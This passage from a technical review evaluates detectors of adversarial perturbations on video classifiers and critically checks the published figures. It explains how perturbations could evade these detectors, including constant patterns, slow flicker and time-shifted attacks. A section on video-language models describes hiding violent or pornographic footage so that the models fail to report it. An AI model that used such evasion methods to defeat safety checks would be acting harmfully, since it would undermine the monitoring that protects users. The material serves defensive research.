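Applying softmax to the whole list makes all frames share one total probability, so a frame whose highest raw score is 5 below the highest score in the clip gets very little of it. Changing that frame's prediction therefore barely changes s, unless the LSTM carries the change into frames with higher scores.

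### What AdvIT's first results cover

The action-recognition test used the sparse attack from Wei and colleagues' (2019) *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, the early attack on CNN-LSTM models mentioned above. On UCF-101, this attack fooled the classifier 59.7% of the time with only one frame altered. Xiao and colleagues report a detection rate above 95% over four tasks, including action recognition, and *PAT* reports an AUC of 97% for AdvIT against the sparse attack.

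This is a good result, but the test covered only one attack and one type of model. That model also suits the method because it outputs scores for every frame. A 3D network such as I3D outputs one set of scores for the whole clip, so fewer outputs can reveal a disagreement at a single frame. The perturbation also reappears in the pseudo clip one frame late, because the pseudo frame that follows an altered frame is made from that altered frame. Detection therefore depends on how much the warping has damaged the perturbation.

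The other three tasks are semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of a frame), human pose estimation and object detection. When the attacker perturbed each frame independently, AUCs were 100% in every segmentation test, 98% to 100% for pose and 97% to 100% for object detection. The pseudo frames didn't need to be accurate. Xiao and colleagues still detected every segmentation attack after adding enough noise to the flow to raise the pseudo frames' average error from about 0.05 to 0.16.

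These scores are weak evidence about action recognition. One of the segmentation attacks made the model's label map spell out "ICCV 2019", and another made it show 19 stripes. A consistency check can compare thousands of labelled pixels in such a map, but an action-recognition model outputs only one label for the clip.

Stronger attacks were also harder to detect on two of these tasks. With only the previous frame, raising the pixel limit from 2 to 32 lowered the AUC from 98.4% to 96.3% for pose estimation and from 98.3% to 83.5% for object detection. With five previous frames, the AUC for object detection was still 95.15% at the higher limit. Larger perturbations may survive warping better and so mislead the model on the pseudo frame too, in which case this kind of detector won't necessarily catch them easily. When Mumcu and Yilmaz later ran AdvIT on four newer action classifiers, it did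 well against PGD-v but fell below chance in half of all their test cases.

### Comparing the labels of adjacent frames

A simpler check needs no optical flow. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, compared the labels a classifier gives to adjacent frames. They used a CNN with an LSTM but removed the links between the LSTM's steps, so that each label depends on only one frame. They argue that a network amplifies small differences from layer to layer, so slightly different noise in two similar frames can lead to different labels, while similar clean frames usually get the same label.

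Let f(n) be the label of frame n. An "exception frame" is one whose label differs from the labels of both its neighbours, and the exception index is their share of the T frames:

α = (1/T) Σ [f(n−1) ≠ f(n) and f(n+1) ≠ f(n)].

The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The detector classifies a video as clean if α is below 0.175, sparsely attacked if α is at least 0.175 but below 0.3, and densely attacked (with every frame perturbed) if α is 0.3 or above.

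The formula can miss attacks and flag clean clips. In a 40-frame clip, an index of 0.175 requires seven exception frames. An attack that changes one frame's label gives an index of 1/40, or 0.025, so the clip passes as clean. If two adjacent frames both change from "juggling" to "skydiving", neither is an exception, because each agrees with the other. An attack that gives all 40 frames the same wrong label produces an index of zero. A clean clip that is hard to classify can score as high as an attacked one, because the index measures how unstable the labels are.

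Jia and colleagues plotted the index for 400 videos and described the groups as separable by simple thresholds, but their other figures are much less encouraging. They chose the first threshold using 500 clean UCF-101 videos and 1,000 adversarial versions, half sparse and half dense. At a threshold of 0.175, recall (the true positive rate) was 88% and precision (the share of flagged videos that are adversarial) was 68%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 77%, the highest for any of the eight thresholds they tried. Flagging every video in that mix would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and an F1 score of 80%.

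Some of the reported figures are also impossible with the stated mix of 1,000 adversarial and 500 clean videos. At a threshold of 0.075, recall was 95% and precision 58%, which would mean 950 adversarial videos caught and about 688 false alarms, more than the number of clean videos. At the chosen threshold, the false positive rate would be 83% with the stated mix, or about 41% if the precision figures assume equal numbers of clean and adversarial videos. Either rate would be too high for a detector used on its own.

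The second threshold, which separates sparse from dense attacks, had a best F1 score of 65%, lower than the 67% that would result from labelling every adversarial video dense.

Jia and colleagues could tolerate false alarms because they used detection only to choose a correction method. Their system rebuilds altered frames from neighbouring ones if the attack is sparse, and cleans every frame with a compression network if it is dense. Rebuilding frames lowered accuracy on clean videos by only one or two points, so a false alarm does little harm. On a mix of clean, sparse and dense videos, the full system raised accuracy from 26% to 48%. The compression network alone reached 44%, so the detector contributed at most a small part of the gain.

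*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), by Lo and Patel, objects that this approach was tested only in a black-box setting. The objection makes sense if "black-box" refers to the attacker's knowledge of the defence, since the sparse attack has white-box access to the classifier. In this report's terms, the attacks were static.

### PAT: looking for noise in the difference between frames

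*PAT*, a 2021 preprint published in 2022, leaves the target model out of the check. The name stands for pseudo-adversarial training. For each frame, the detector computes a "transition frame", the average of the previous and next frames minus the current one:

X_t^tr = (X_{t−1} + X_{t+1}) / 2 − X_t.

A transition frame is the average of a frame's two neighbours minus the frame itself. A background pixel that stays at 100 gives zero, as does one that brightens steadily from 100 to 104 to 108. If noise raises the middle value of a constant pixel by 8, the transition frame contains −8 at that position. The subtraction therefore removes most of the scene and leaves the noise along with fast or uneven movement. The first and last frames have only one neighbour, which is used in place of the average.

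A small CNN then classifies each transition frame as clean or adversarial. It trains without any real attacks, using transition frames from ordinary videos as clean examples and the same frames with added Gaussian noise as adversarial ones. The noise strength, σ, varies randomly from frame to frame between 0.0001 and 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the upper end is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

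Training on transition frames and varying σ both improve detection. *PAT* defines the frame detection rate as the share of frames that the CNN classifies correctly. When the CNN trained on the original frames, this rate was close to chance, at 52.31% for the sparse attack and 51.12% for the dense one. With transition frames and a fixed σ of 0.01, it rose to 80.12% for the sparse attack but only 64.65% for the dense one. Varying σ brought both rates above 83%.

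The detector flags a video when the CNN flags at least three of its frames. The researchers chose this threshold by trial, because lower values caused more false alarms and higher ones caused more missed attacks. The threshold is a hyperparameter, which undercuts their statement that PAT, unlike the method of Jia and colleagues, adds none for detection.

Altering a single frame can affect three transition frames. If only frame t has a perturbation δ, its own transition frame contains −δ, and those of its two neighbours each contain δ/2. The CNN may therefore flag all three frames, although the two neighbours are unaltered and flagging them counts as an error under the frame-by-frame labels.

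The main results use Wei and colleagues' sparse attack and a dense attack from *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, the 2018 paper on universal patterns.

| Dataset and target model | Attack | Frame detection rate | Video detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, CNN with LSTM | Sparse, 9 of 40 frames | 83.62% | 92.86% | 97.6% |
| UCF-101, CNN with LSTM | Dense, all 40 frames | 83.46% | 88.25% | 94.1% |
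| Jester, C3D | Sparse, 4 of 16 frames | 75.9% | 80.7% | not given |

The rates for whole videos are lower than the rates for frames would suggest. If the CNN had an 83% chance of catching each altered frame and its errors were independent, it would catch at least three out of 40, or even out of nine, almost every time. Its misses may cluster in attacked videos that show hardly any trace in any frame, or the video rate may include false alarms on clean clips. The published formula doesn't show which explanation is right. As printed, it multiplies the verdicts for all frames, so it would flag a video only if every frame looked adversarial, which contradicts the three-frame rule.

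False alarms depend heavily on how often the CNN flags clean frames. With 40 frames and independent errors, it can flag only about 2% of clean frames to keep the video-level false positive rate below 5%. If errors were equally common on clean and altered frames, the frame results would imply that it flags 16% of clean frames, which would cause an alarm on about 97% of clean videos. The AUCs rule out a false positive rate that high, so the CNN must do considerably better on clean frames, or its false alarms must cluster too.

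Jester is the harder dataset, as one would expect. A hand close to a webcam moves fast and changes direction, which leaves real movement in the transition frame. The clips are also short. With four altered frames, each detected 75.9% of the time, the three-frame rule would catch about 75% of videos, close to the reported 80.7%. Perturbation that spills over into neighbouring frames might explain the difference.

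### The comparison with earlier detectors

*PAT* reports gains of about 17% over Jia and colleagues' detector and 0.6% over AdvIT. Its comparison table lists an AUC of 97% for AdvIT against the sparse attack, but no result for the dense attack or the mixture. For Jia and colleagues' detector, it lists only 77% on the mixture. These figures were probably copied from the earlier publications, since the paper doesn't describe running either detector, and the missing results would have been easy to add if both had been run.

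If so, the comparisons mean little. AdvIT's test used Inception V2 for the frames, while the target model in *PAT* used ResNet-152, so a gap of 0.6 points could come from the different image networks or the choice of clips. The 77% is more doubtful because it matches the best F1 score reported by Jia and colleagues, and an F1 score at one threshold is not an AUC. But they also published an ROC curve, so the 77% could be an AUC calculated from it and the match a coincidence.

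The AUC of 94.2% that *PAT* reports for its own detector on a mixture of both attacks also needs care. For a fixed detector and a fixed set of clean videos, the AUC on a mixture is the weighted average of the AUCs on its parts. An equal mixture of sparse attacks (97.6%) and dense attacks (94.1%) would give about 95.9%. An AUC of 94.2% would require sparse attacks to make up at most about 6% of the adversarial videos, even allowing for rounding. Either almost all the attacks in the mixture were dense or the clean videos differed between tests.

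### Perturbations that cancel out

The transition frame of an adversarial clip is the transition frame of the clean clip plus the same operation applied to the perturbation:

X̂_t^tr = X_t^tr + (δ_{t−1} + δ_{t+1}) / 2 − δ_t.

If the perturbation is the same pattern d in every frame, it adds (d + d)/2 − d = 0 to the CNN's input. The CNN then receives the same input as for the clean clip, however large d is, so further training can't help. The special rule for the first and last frames also gives zero, because it computes d − d. A pattern that grows steadily, δ_t = a + bt, cancels everywhere except at the two ends. In practice, a faint trace may remain because a few pixels near black or white will reach the limit of the valid range and lossy compression will disturb the pattern slightly.

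Some attacks add the same perturbation to every frame, so it should cancel when a detector compares neighbouring frames. One such attack, a fixed 2D texture, comes from the same 2018 work as the dense attack in the *PAT* experiments. It fooled C3D practically as often as the version that changes over time. PAT's AUC of 94.1% applies to a dense attack that varies between frames, and an attacker could have switched to the fixed texture with almost no drop in success rate. FeatureFool's perturbation should also cancel, because it lays one imprint over the whole clip.

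A fixed texture is less certain to get past AdvIT. The pseudo frame keeps the texture in place where nothing moves, apart from shifts caused by the noise that AdvIT adds to the flow. But warping carries the texture along with any moving object, which may weaken the texture's effect.

### Flickering, in numbers

The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues does change from frame to frame, but it can do so slowly. Suppose that the colour offset rises and falls as a wave, δ_t = A cos(2πt/P), with height A and a period of P frames. The trace in the transition frame is then also a wave, with height A(1 − cos(2π/P)). For a flicker of 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale:

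| Period P | Share that remains | Height of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 frames | 2.00 | 16 steps |
| 4 frames | 1.00 | 8 steps |
| 10 frames | 0.19 | 1.5 steps |
| 30 frames | 0.02 | 0.17 steps |

At the peak of the slowest wave, three successive offsets are about 7.83, 8 and 7.83. Subtracting the middle offset from the average of the outer two gives −0.17, which is smaller in magnitude than the smallest change that ordinary digital video can store. For a flicker that reverses at every frame, the same calculation gives a value twice the size of the flicker.

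Pony and colleagues' measurements allow an estimate of where real attacks fall. For a wave of this kind, the average trace is roughly the roughness squared, divided by twice the thickness. Their single-video attacks on I3D had an average thickness of 1.0% of the pixel range and a roughness of 0.83%, which gives a trace of about 0.34%, or 0.9 steps. This is only an estimate because real flicker isn't a perfect wave, but the average trace cannot exceed the roughness, about 2 steps here.

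The two perturbations made for one juggling clip differ far more in the traces they would leave. The thinner one, with a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%, would leave a trace of about 10 steps. The thicker one, with a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%, would leave a trace of about 0.8 steps. Its changes are two and a half times as large, but its trace would be only about a twelfth as strong. Viewers would also find it harder to notice.

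To make flicker less visible, Pony and colleagues penalise the quantity δ_{t−1} − 2δ_t + δ_{t+1}, which is twice the perturbation's contribution to the transition frame. An attacker who reduces visible flicker this way therefore also suppresses the signal that PAT uses, even without knowing about PAT.

PAT's training probably makes flickering attacks even harder to detect. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, and over a frame of 112 × 112 pixels the changes average out to almost nothing, so the CNN's adversarial training examples contain grain but practically no uniform shifts in colour. Its clean examples come from real videos, in which lamps flicker and cameras adjust their exposure, so the CNN may learn to treat uniform shifts as harmless. *PAT* doesn't test the detector against flickering, so this reasoning is unconfirmed, and it is least certain for the universal flicker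 patterns, which are much larger and rougher.

AdvIT also has trouble detecting flickering. Warping moves pixels without correcting their colour, so each pseudo frame keeps the tint of an earlier frame, and the pseudo clip flickers much like the real one after a short delay. Pony and colleagues also made a flicker pattern that fooled I3D 83.1% of the time without being synchronised to the video. A delay would do little to weaken that pattern, so the model could make the same mistake on both clips and AdvIT would find no inconsistency. In Mumcu and Yilmaz's tests, AdvIT performed below chance against flickering on three of four models.

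### The price of a smooth perturbation

The protection these detectors offer depends partly on what an attacker loses by making the perturbation smooth over time. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) gives some indication from a related problem, adding perturbations to videos to stop people from using them to customise video-generating models. A PGD perturbation with no constraint over time gave the strongest protection at first, but smoothing the video over time erased that protection. PSNR, a standard measure of image fidelity, rose by more than 20 decibels after each of three filters, compared with less than 3 for perturbations designed to be consistent over time.

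The results support the premise that unconstrained noise varies quickly between frames, but they also suggest that an attacker can avoid this variation with a modest loss of attack strength. The task was different, so the loss could be larger or smaller when fooling an action classifier. The U3D and StyleFool attacks already trade some strength for consistency between frames, and Song and colleagues consider AdvIT less effective against both.

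## Detectors that alter the video and compare predictions

Some detectors alter the video slightly, run the target model again and check whether the prediction changes. AdvIT does this by rebuilding each frame from an earlier one. A clean clip of juggling contains plenty of evidence for its label, such as the balls and the raised hands, and slightly blurring the frames or swapping a few of them leaves most of it intact. An attacker's perturbation is more fragile because it consists of many tiny changes tuned to jointly produce a wrong label for one exact arrangement of pixels and frames. Disturbing that arrangement may break their combined effect, and the prediction should then change, often back to the right label.

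### Transform, classify again, measure the gap

Let p(X) be the target model's class probabilities for clip X, and let T be a transformation that should be harmless. The detection score is

s(X) = D(p(X), p(T(X))),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The method needs no attack examples and no retraining, but each transformation costs at least one more run of the target model.

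Any corrective defence that works on the input can serve as T, and the prediction on the transformed video doesn't have to be right. If an attack changes the prediction from "juggling balls" to "skydiving" and the transformation then changes it to "archery", the correction has failed, but the detector can still flag the video because the two predictions differ.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) developed this method for images in *Feature Squeezing*. Their "squeezers" round colour values to fewer levels, replace each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, or average similar patches from different parts of the picture. A useful squeezer must undo the perturbation's effect on adversarial images and barely affect predictions on clean ones. To compute D, they add up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities for the original and squeezed images, which gives a score from 0 to 2. Since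 an operator can't know which attack to expect, the detector runs several squeezers and keeps the highest score. This catches more attacks, but each clean image is also scored by whichever squeezer changes its prediction most.

With thresholds chosen so that at most 5% of clean training images exceeded them, the best combinations caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. False positive rates on new images were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. All the attacks were static. Detection rates also varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of FGSM images and 55% of images from its iterated form, the two image attacks most similar to FGSM-v and PGD-v. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks' larger perturbations are harder to remove by squeezing.

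JPEG compression and random resizing are two other transformations from work on images. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) starts from the idea that JPEG compression is unlikely to have produced a perturbed image, so compressing the image again may remove part of the perturbation. This often worked for small FGSM perturbations but failed for larger ones. Random resizing scales the image to a random size and pads the edges. It relies on the perturbation working only at the scale and alignment the attacker optimised it for, according to Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* Another image detector, ADDITION, adds random noise, removes it with a denoiser and compares the predictions, according to *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025).

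### Why action models tolerate reordered frames

A video, unlike a still image, can be transformed by changing the order of its frames. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D all classified correctly. When they filled each clip with copies of one frame, which removes all movement, the models still classified 62% to 69% of the videos correctly. Putting all the frames in random order lowered accuracy less.

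A clip can keep its label when its frames are shuffled, mainly because the models rely heavily on scenery and objects. One riding clip, showing a horse, a rider and a horse farm, kept its label in all 100 random orders tried. A clip of someone eating chips lost its label much more easily, since the wooden wall and hand it showed could appear in clips of many actions.

A test with artificial eight-frame videos supports this explanation. The trained network classified shuffled videos well when both an object and the movement indicated the class, but its accuracy under full shuffling fell to 28.7% when only the direction of movement did. Guessing among the eight classes would give 12.5%, so some information about movement survived. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this information comes from groups of frames that happen to stay in order. If a horse appears on the left, then in the middle, then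 on the right, those frames still show it walking to the right, even if the gaps between them are uneven.

### Why perturbations may not

The same researchers attacked the 1,900 videos with I-FGSM, limiting each pixel value's change to 4 out of 255. The attack cut accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Shuffling the attacked frames restored accuracy to above 50% on every model except X3D.

Part of the explanation is that the attack optimises all frames together, so the perturbation has a pattern over time. When Hwang and colleagues forced I-FGSM to add the same perturbation to every frame, accuracy under attack rose to 17.9% on I3D, 27.5% on SlowFast, 26.6% on ir-CSN and 8.3% on X3D. The position of each frame also matters. When they filled a clip with copies of one attacked frame, the perturbation still matched the picture, but nearly every copy was in a position the perturbation wasn't made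 for. Accuracy rose to between 46% and 61%, not far below the figures for copies of a clean frame.

The test with identical perturbations also points to a weakness. If every frame carries the same pattern d, shuffling moves the frames but leaves d on each of them:

S(X + d) = S(X) + d,

where S is the shuffle. The attacker loses some strength by accepting this restriction, but the attack still fooled the four models on 72.5% to 91.7% of clips. The experiment didn't go on to shuffle those clips. The attack might lose some of its effect anyway, because the attacker tuned d to the frames in their original order.

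### The shuffling defence

The defence limits how far frames can move. To fill a block of h₂ positions starting at position t, it picks a random starting frame no more than h₁ frames from t, but not t itself, and copies h₂ consecutive frames from there. With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, for example, positions 10 to 12 might receive frames 14 to 16. It picks the starting frame for each block independently, so some frames can appear twice and others not at all. It repeats this ten times and combines the predictions.

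A larger h₂ preserves more natural movement, which helps on clean clips, but also more of the perturbation's pattern. The best h₁ depends on the model. On SlowFast, a perturbation made for one frame also works four frames away, so Hwang and colleagues kept h₁ at 2. On ir-CSN and X3D, perturbations carry over easily between nearby frames, so the researchers set h₁ to 16. They chose these values after comparing accuracy on clean and I-FGSM clips, which makes the I-FGSM results look somewhat better than they would with settings chosen in advance.

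The table gives accuracy with the defence. For the attacks, it also gives accuracy without the defence, before the arrow.

| Target model | Clean | I-FGSM | One Frame Attack | Flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% → 94.1% | 0.4% → 97.7% | 29.3% → 82.8% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% → 89.1% | 3.3% → 95.4% | 36.1% → 80.4% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% → 70.3% | 9.9% → 86.5% | 31.9% → 71.2% |
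| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% → 37.6% | 1.7% → 48.3% | 36.7% → 73.3% |

The One Frame Attack has no pattern over time for shuffling to disrupt, but shuffling can still move the altered frame away from the position where the model is vulnerable, or drop the frame altogether.

These results give a rough estimate of how well the defence would work as a detector that flags every video whose label it changes. All the clean videos were classified correctly before the defence was applied, so the false positive rate equals the accuracy lost: 2.3% on I3D, 4.1% on SlowFast, 9.2% on X3D and 11.9% on ir-CSN. Every attacked video that regains its correct label would be flagged, so the detector would catch at least 94% of successful I-FGSM attacks on I3D, 89% on SlowFast, 68% on ir-CSN and 36% on X3D. The true detection rates could be higher, because the detector would also flag videos that moved from one wrong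 label to another. The detector would work well against this attack on I3D, but it might miss most attacks on X3D.

### Measuring the shift in probabilities

Mumcu and Yilmaz's shuffling detector uses the KL divergence between the target model's probabilities for the original video and for the shuffled one. This can detect a shift too small to change the label. They don't state which distribution comes first in the formula. The example below puts the original first and uses three classes (juggling, skydiving and archery). Both clips show juggling.

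| Clip | Original probabilities | After shuffling | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 1.35 |

For the adversarial clip, the sum is 0.04 × log(0.04/0.75) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.20) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.05). The terms are about −0.12, 1.48 and −0.02, and they total 1.35 when added before rounding. The score is high mainly because the probability of "skydiving" falls from 0.95 to 0.20. Swapping the two distributions would raise the adversarial score to 1.97 and leave the clean score at 0.03. Any threshold between the clean and adversarial scores separates the two clips.

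The detector fails if shuffling barely disturbs the attack. Suppose the adversarial clip's probabilities after shuffling are 0.06, 0.92 and 0.02. The divergence is then 0.007, lower than the clean clip's 0.03. A confident wrong prediction that survives shuffling can therefore look more stable than a clean one. This may be why the shuffling detector sometimes did worse than chance, with AUCs ranging from 0.211 to 0.988.

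It also fails if shuffling destroys the evidence in a clean clip. If the clean clip's probabilities become 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, its score is 1.49, which is higher than the adversarial clip's score in the table. No threshold could then detect the adversarial clip without also flagging the clean one.

### Transformations that are too weak

Xu and colleagues found that rounding each colour channel of CIFAR-10 images to 5 bits, or 32 levels, lowered accuracy on clean images only from 94.8% to 94.6%. But it raised accuracy on attacked images only from 2% to 21%, and used alone as a detector, it caught 31% of successful attacks.

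JPEG compression seems to be even weaker on video. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it against PGD on SlowFast and a non-local network (a 3D CNN with added attention layers), using about a hundred videos each from UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. JPEG changed accuracy under attack by at most two percentage points, while shuffling raised that accuracy from 4–9% to 74–86%.

Shuffling barely helped against temporal translation (TT), another attack in the same tests. Accuracy was between 5% and 12% without a defence and between 4% and 13% with shuffling. TT combines gradients from copies of the clip shifted in time, so its perturbation depends much less on exact frame positions. It is a static attack, designed to transfer between models and not to get past shuffling, so an attacker could defeat shuffling without knowing it was in use.

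Rebuilding the clip with a diffusion model disrupted TT much more. Jiang and colleagues' method, VideoPure, raised accuracy to between 55% and 68%, and an older diffusion method, DiffPure, raised it to between 72% and 79%. Both kept clean accuracy at 91% or higher. Either could replace shuffling in the recipe, but running a diffusion model on every clip takes far more computation than reordering frames.

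Plinskiy and colleagues found shuffling ineffective even against I-FGSM, where it raised average accuracy only from 5.2% to 5.3%. Their limit on pixel changes was twice that of Hwang and colleagues, and they ran attacks with the defence in place where possible, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Cropping and resizing worked much better against one attack than another, raising accuracy only to 9.2% under I-FGSM but from 9.2% to 56.0% under an attack by Korhonen.

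### Transformations that are too strong

Xu and colleagues reduced each colour channel of the CIFAR-10 images to a single bit, either fully on or fully off. This changed the predictions for so many clean images that keeping false alarms near 5% required a threshold of 1.9997, out of a maximum of 2. The detector then caught only 1.3% of attacks. Median smoothing had the same problem to a lesser degree. Enlarging the window from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 pixels raised the threshold from 1.13 to 1.94 and cut the detection rate from 84% to 49%.

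Whether shuffling is too strong depends on the videos. *VidConv* (2022) reports that several models lost about 3% of their accuracy or less when frames were randomly shuffled on Kinetics-400, but that the effect was more obvious on Something-Something V2. Clips in the latter dataset show simple actions with everyday objects, such as pushing something from left to right, and frame order often decides the label. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017) also found frame order critical on Something-Something. In *Only Time Can Tell* (2019), human viewers' accuracy dropped sharply on shuffled clips from some classes in both Kinetics and Something-Something. Shuffling should cause similar trouble on Jester, whose hand gestures also depend on frame order.

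A defender could shuffle such videos more gently by moving whole segments. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested four recent video encoders on Something-Something V2, and all of them kept moderate accuracy under this kind of shuffle. Interleaving the frames, which separates neighbours, destroyed the accuracy of one encoder, VideoMAEv2. But moving whole segments also keeps the perturbation's pattern intact within each segment, as a large h₂ does, so it may be too weak to disturb the attack.

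### A pattern shared by every frame

FeatureFool, the attack that lays one faint imprint over the whole clip, provides a nearly direct test of the weakness described above. Tang and colleagues tested the shuffling defence on 100 FeatureFool videos per dataset and model, and between 62% and 66% still fooled C3D or I3D. They attribute this to every frame still carrying the same imprint after shuffling. For four older attacks, only 33% to 55% of the videos remained effective.

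How much shuffling helped depends on whether the 100 videos tested included failed attacks. Without a defence, FeatureFool succeeded 70% to 74% of the time. If failed attacks were included, shuffling lowered that rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points. If all 100 videos had fooled the model beforehand, shuffling corrected more than a third of them.

The experiment measured whether shuffling restored the correct label, not whether it could reveal an attack. It counted an attack as still effective if the model gave any wrong label after shuffling, even one different from the label it gave before, which a detector could have flagged. Tang and colleagues also didn't measure how much the probabilities changed or how often clean videos would trigger an alarm. The result makes it likely that a shuffling detector would miss many FeatureFool videos, but it doesn't give a detection rate.

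### Video-language models

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven input defences on models that answer questions about videos in words. The attacks hid violent, criminal or pornographic footage in innocent videos, and the researchers kept only videos for which the undefended model had failed to report that footage. They then transformed the frames and asked the model again. Because every original answer was a miss, the share of "yes" answers is close to the share of videos that a detector comparing the two answers would flag. It averaged 4.2% for the ten image defences and 3.4% for VideoPure. The choice of defence explained only 3.1% of the variation in these rates, while the choice of model explained 25.4%.

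Such low rates don't refute the case for comparing predictions, because the hidden footage isn't a finely tuned perturbation and there is little reason to expect a small change to break its effect. A detector that compared probabilities might also detect shifts that leave the answer at "no". But the study found a practical obstacle that would also make it harder to detect attacks with ordinary perturbations. These models receive only 32 frames spread over the whole video, so neighbouring frames can be seconds apart. VideoPure estimates optical flow between neighbouring frames, and over such gaps the estimate no longer corresponds to real movement. AdvIT's warped frames would have the same problem.

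## Detectors that look for statistical abnormality in the network's features

The target model converts pixels into class probabilities through a series of layers, whose intermediate outputs are called features. A perturbation that changes the predicted label must also change some of these features, even if it is too faint to see and the model assigns the wrong label high confidence. These detectors look for such changes.

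For the last step of the network, the argument is exact. Most classifiers compute the raw score of class c as s_c = w_c·φ(x) + b_c, where φ(x) is the list of features from the second-to-last layer and w_c and b_c are learned weights. If class y leads class c, an attacker who wants c to overtake y must move the features by at least

(s_y − s_c) / ‖w_y − w_c‖₂.

If the original class's logit leads another class's by 6, and the difference between their final-layer weight vectors has length 2, the features must move at least 3 units to switch the prediction to that other class. An attacker can't reduce this minimum by making the perturbation less visible in the pixels.

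But displaced features need not be abnormal. An attack could push a juggling clip's features across the border and into the middle of those from clean skydiving clips, where they would be ordinary despite having moved a long way. So these detectors rely on the further assumption that attacks leave features in places, or in combinations, that clean videos rarely reach.

### Density, distance and dimension

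Work on images produced several ways to measure how unusual a set of features is. Feinman and colleagues, who also proposed the dropout measure, used kernel density:

K(x) = (1/|S|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖² / σ²).

The sum runs over a set S of clean training inputs z that share the label predicted for x, and σ sets how close a neighbour must be to count as near. An input with many near neighbours in S gets a high density, and an isolated one gets a density close to zero, which suggests an attack.

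The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its mean μ_c and uses a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together:

D(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

D is the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class, measured in units of normal variation. If two features vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 5 adds 0.25 to D in the first and 25 in the second. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues that computes this distance at several layers.

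Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet it grows with the square of the distance, and in a solid with the cube. From the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest clean inputs, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹.

If an input's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 3.5. If they are at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, with almost nothing close by, the LID is about 10.5. Attacked images tend to have higher LID than clean ones, presumably because the perturbation moves them off the thin region that clean data occupy.

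The formula for LID uses only clean data, but LID detectors usually also train a classifier on values from attacked examples, so their performance depends on the attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs for LID on ImageNet. Against PGD, the AUC was 0.98 if the training attacks included PGD and 0.53 if they didn't. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it was only 0.59 even with that attack in training.

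### Larger features, dependent frames

Video makes these measures harder to compute. A layer with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid produces about 200,000 numbers for one image, and 3.2 million for a clip with 16 time steps. A covariance matrix for that many features would have about ten trillion entries. No dataset has enough clips to estimate it, because the estimated matrix has no inverse unless there are more clips than features. The usual solution is to average each channel over space and time, which leaves 64 numbers. But averaging makes short attacks harder to detect, because a perturbation that shifts a channel at only one of the 16 time steps moves the average by a sixteenth of that shift.

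Neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other, so treating each frame as a separate sample adds less information than the same number of independent samples would. If every pair of frames in a 40-frame clip has a correlation of 0.5 in some feature, the clip gives an estimate of that feature's average about as precise as one from two independent frames. The similarity between frames also distorts density and LID scores if frames from one video end up in both the reference set and the test set. Each clean test frame then has near-copies in the reference set and looks far more normal than a frame from a new video would, so the experimenter has to split the data by video.

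### Layer Regression: predicting late features from early ones

*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) presents Layer Regression, a detector that checks whether an input's final features fit its earlier ones, rather than whether they look normal. This could in principle catch the juggling clip that lands among the skydiving clips, since the network's early layers would still respond to balls and hands.

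The method has five steps:

1. Choose a few layers from the early or middle part of the target model. On images, the detector uses three.
2. Cut a fixed slice from the output of each layer and join the slices into one vector, v.
3. Train a small neural network m, with two hidden layers, to predict the target model's second-to-last features φ(x) from v. The training uses only clean inputs and minimises the mean squared error.
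4. For a new input, run the target model once, collect v and φ(x), and use the prediction error as the detection score.
5. Flag the input if the error exceeds a threshold.

Suppose φ has two features. For a clean clip, m might predict (2.0, 0.5) when the true values are (1.8, 0.6), an error of 0.025. An attack that barely changes the early layers' activations might shift the prediction only to (2.1, 0.4) but move the true values to (0.3, 2.2), which raises the error to 3.24.

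The detector had an average AUC of 0.98 across two image datasets, six classifiers and seven static attacks, and added 0.0004 seconds per image. In a small video test, its AUCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Its AUC on images fell to about 0.80 against an attacker who knew about the detector.

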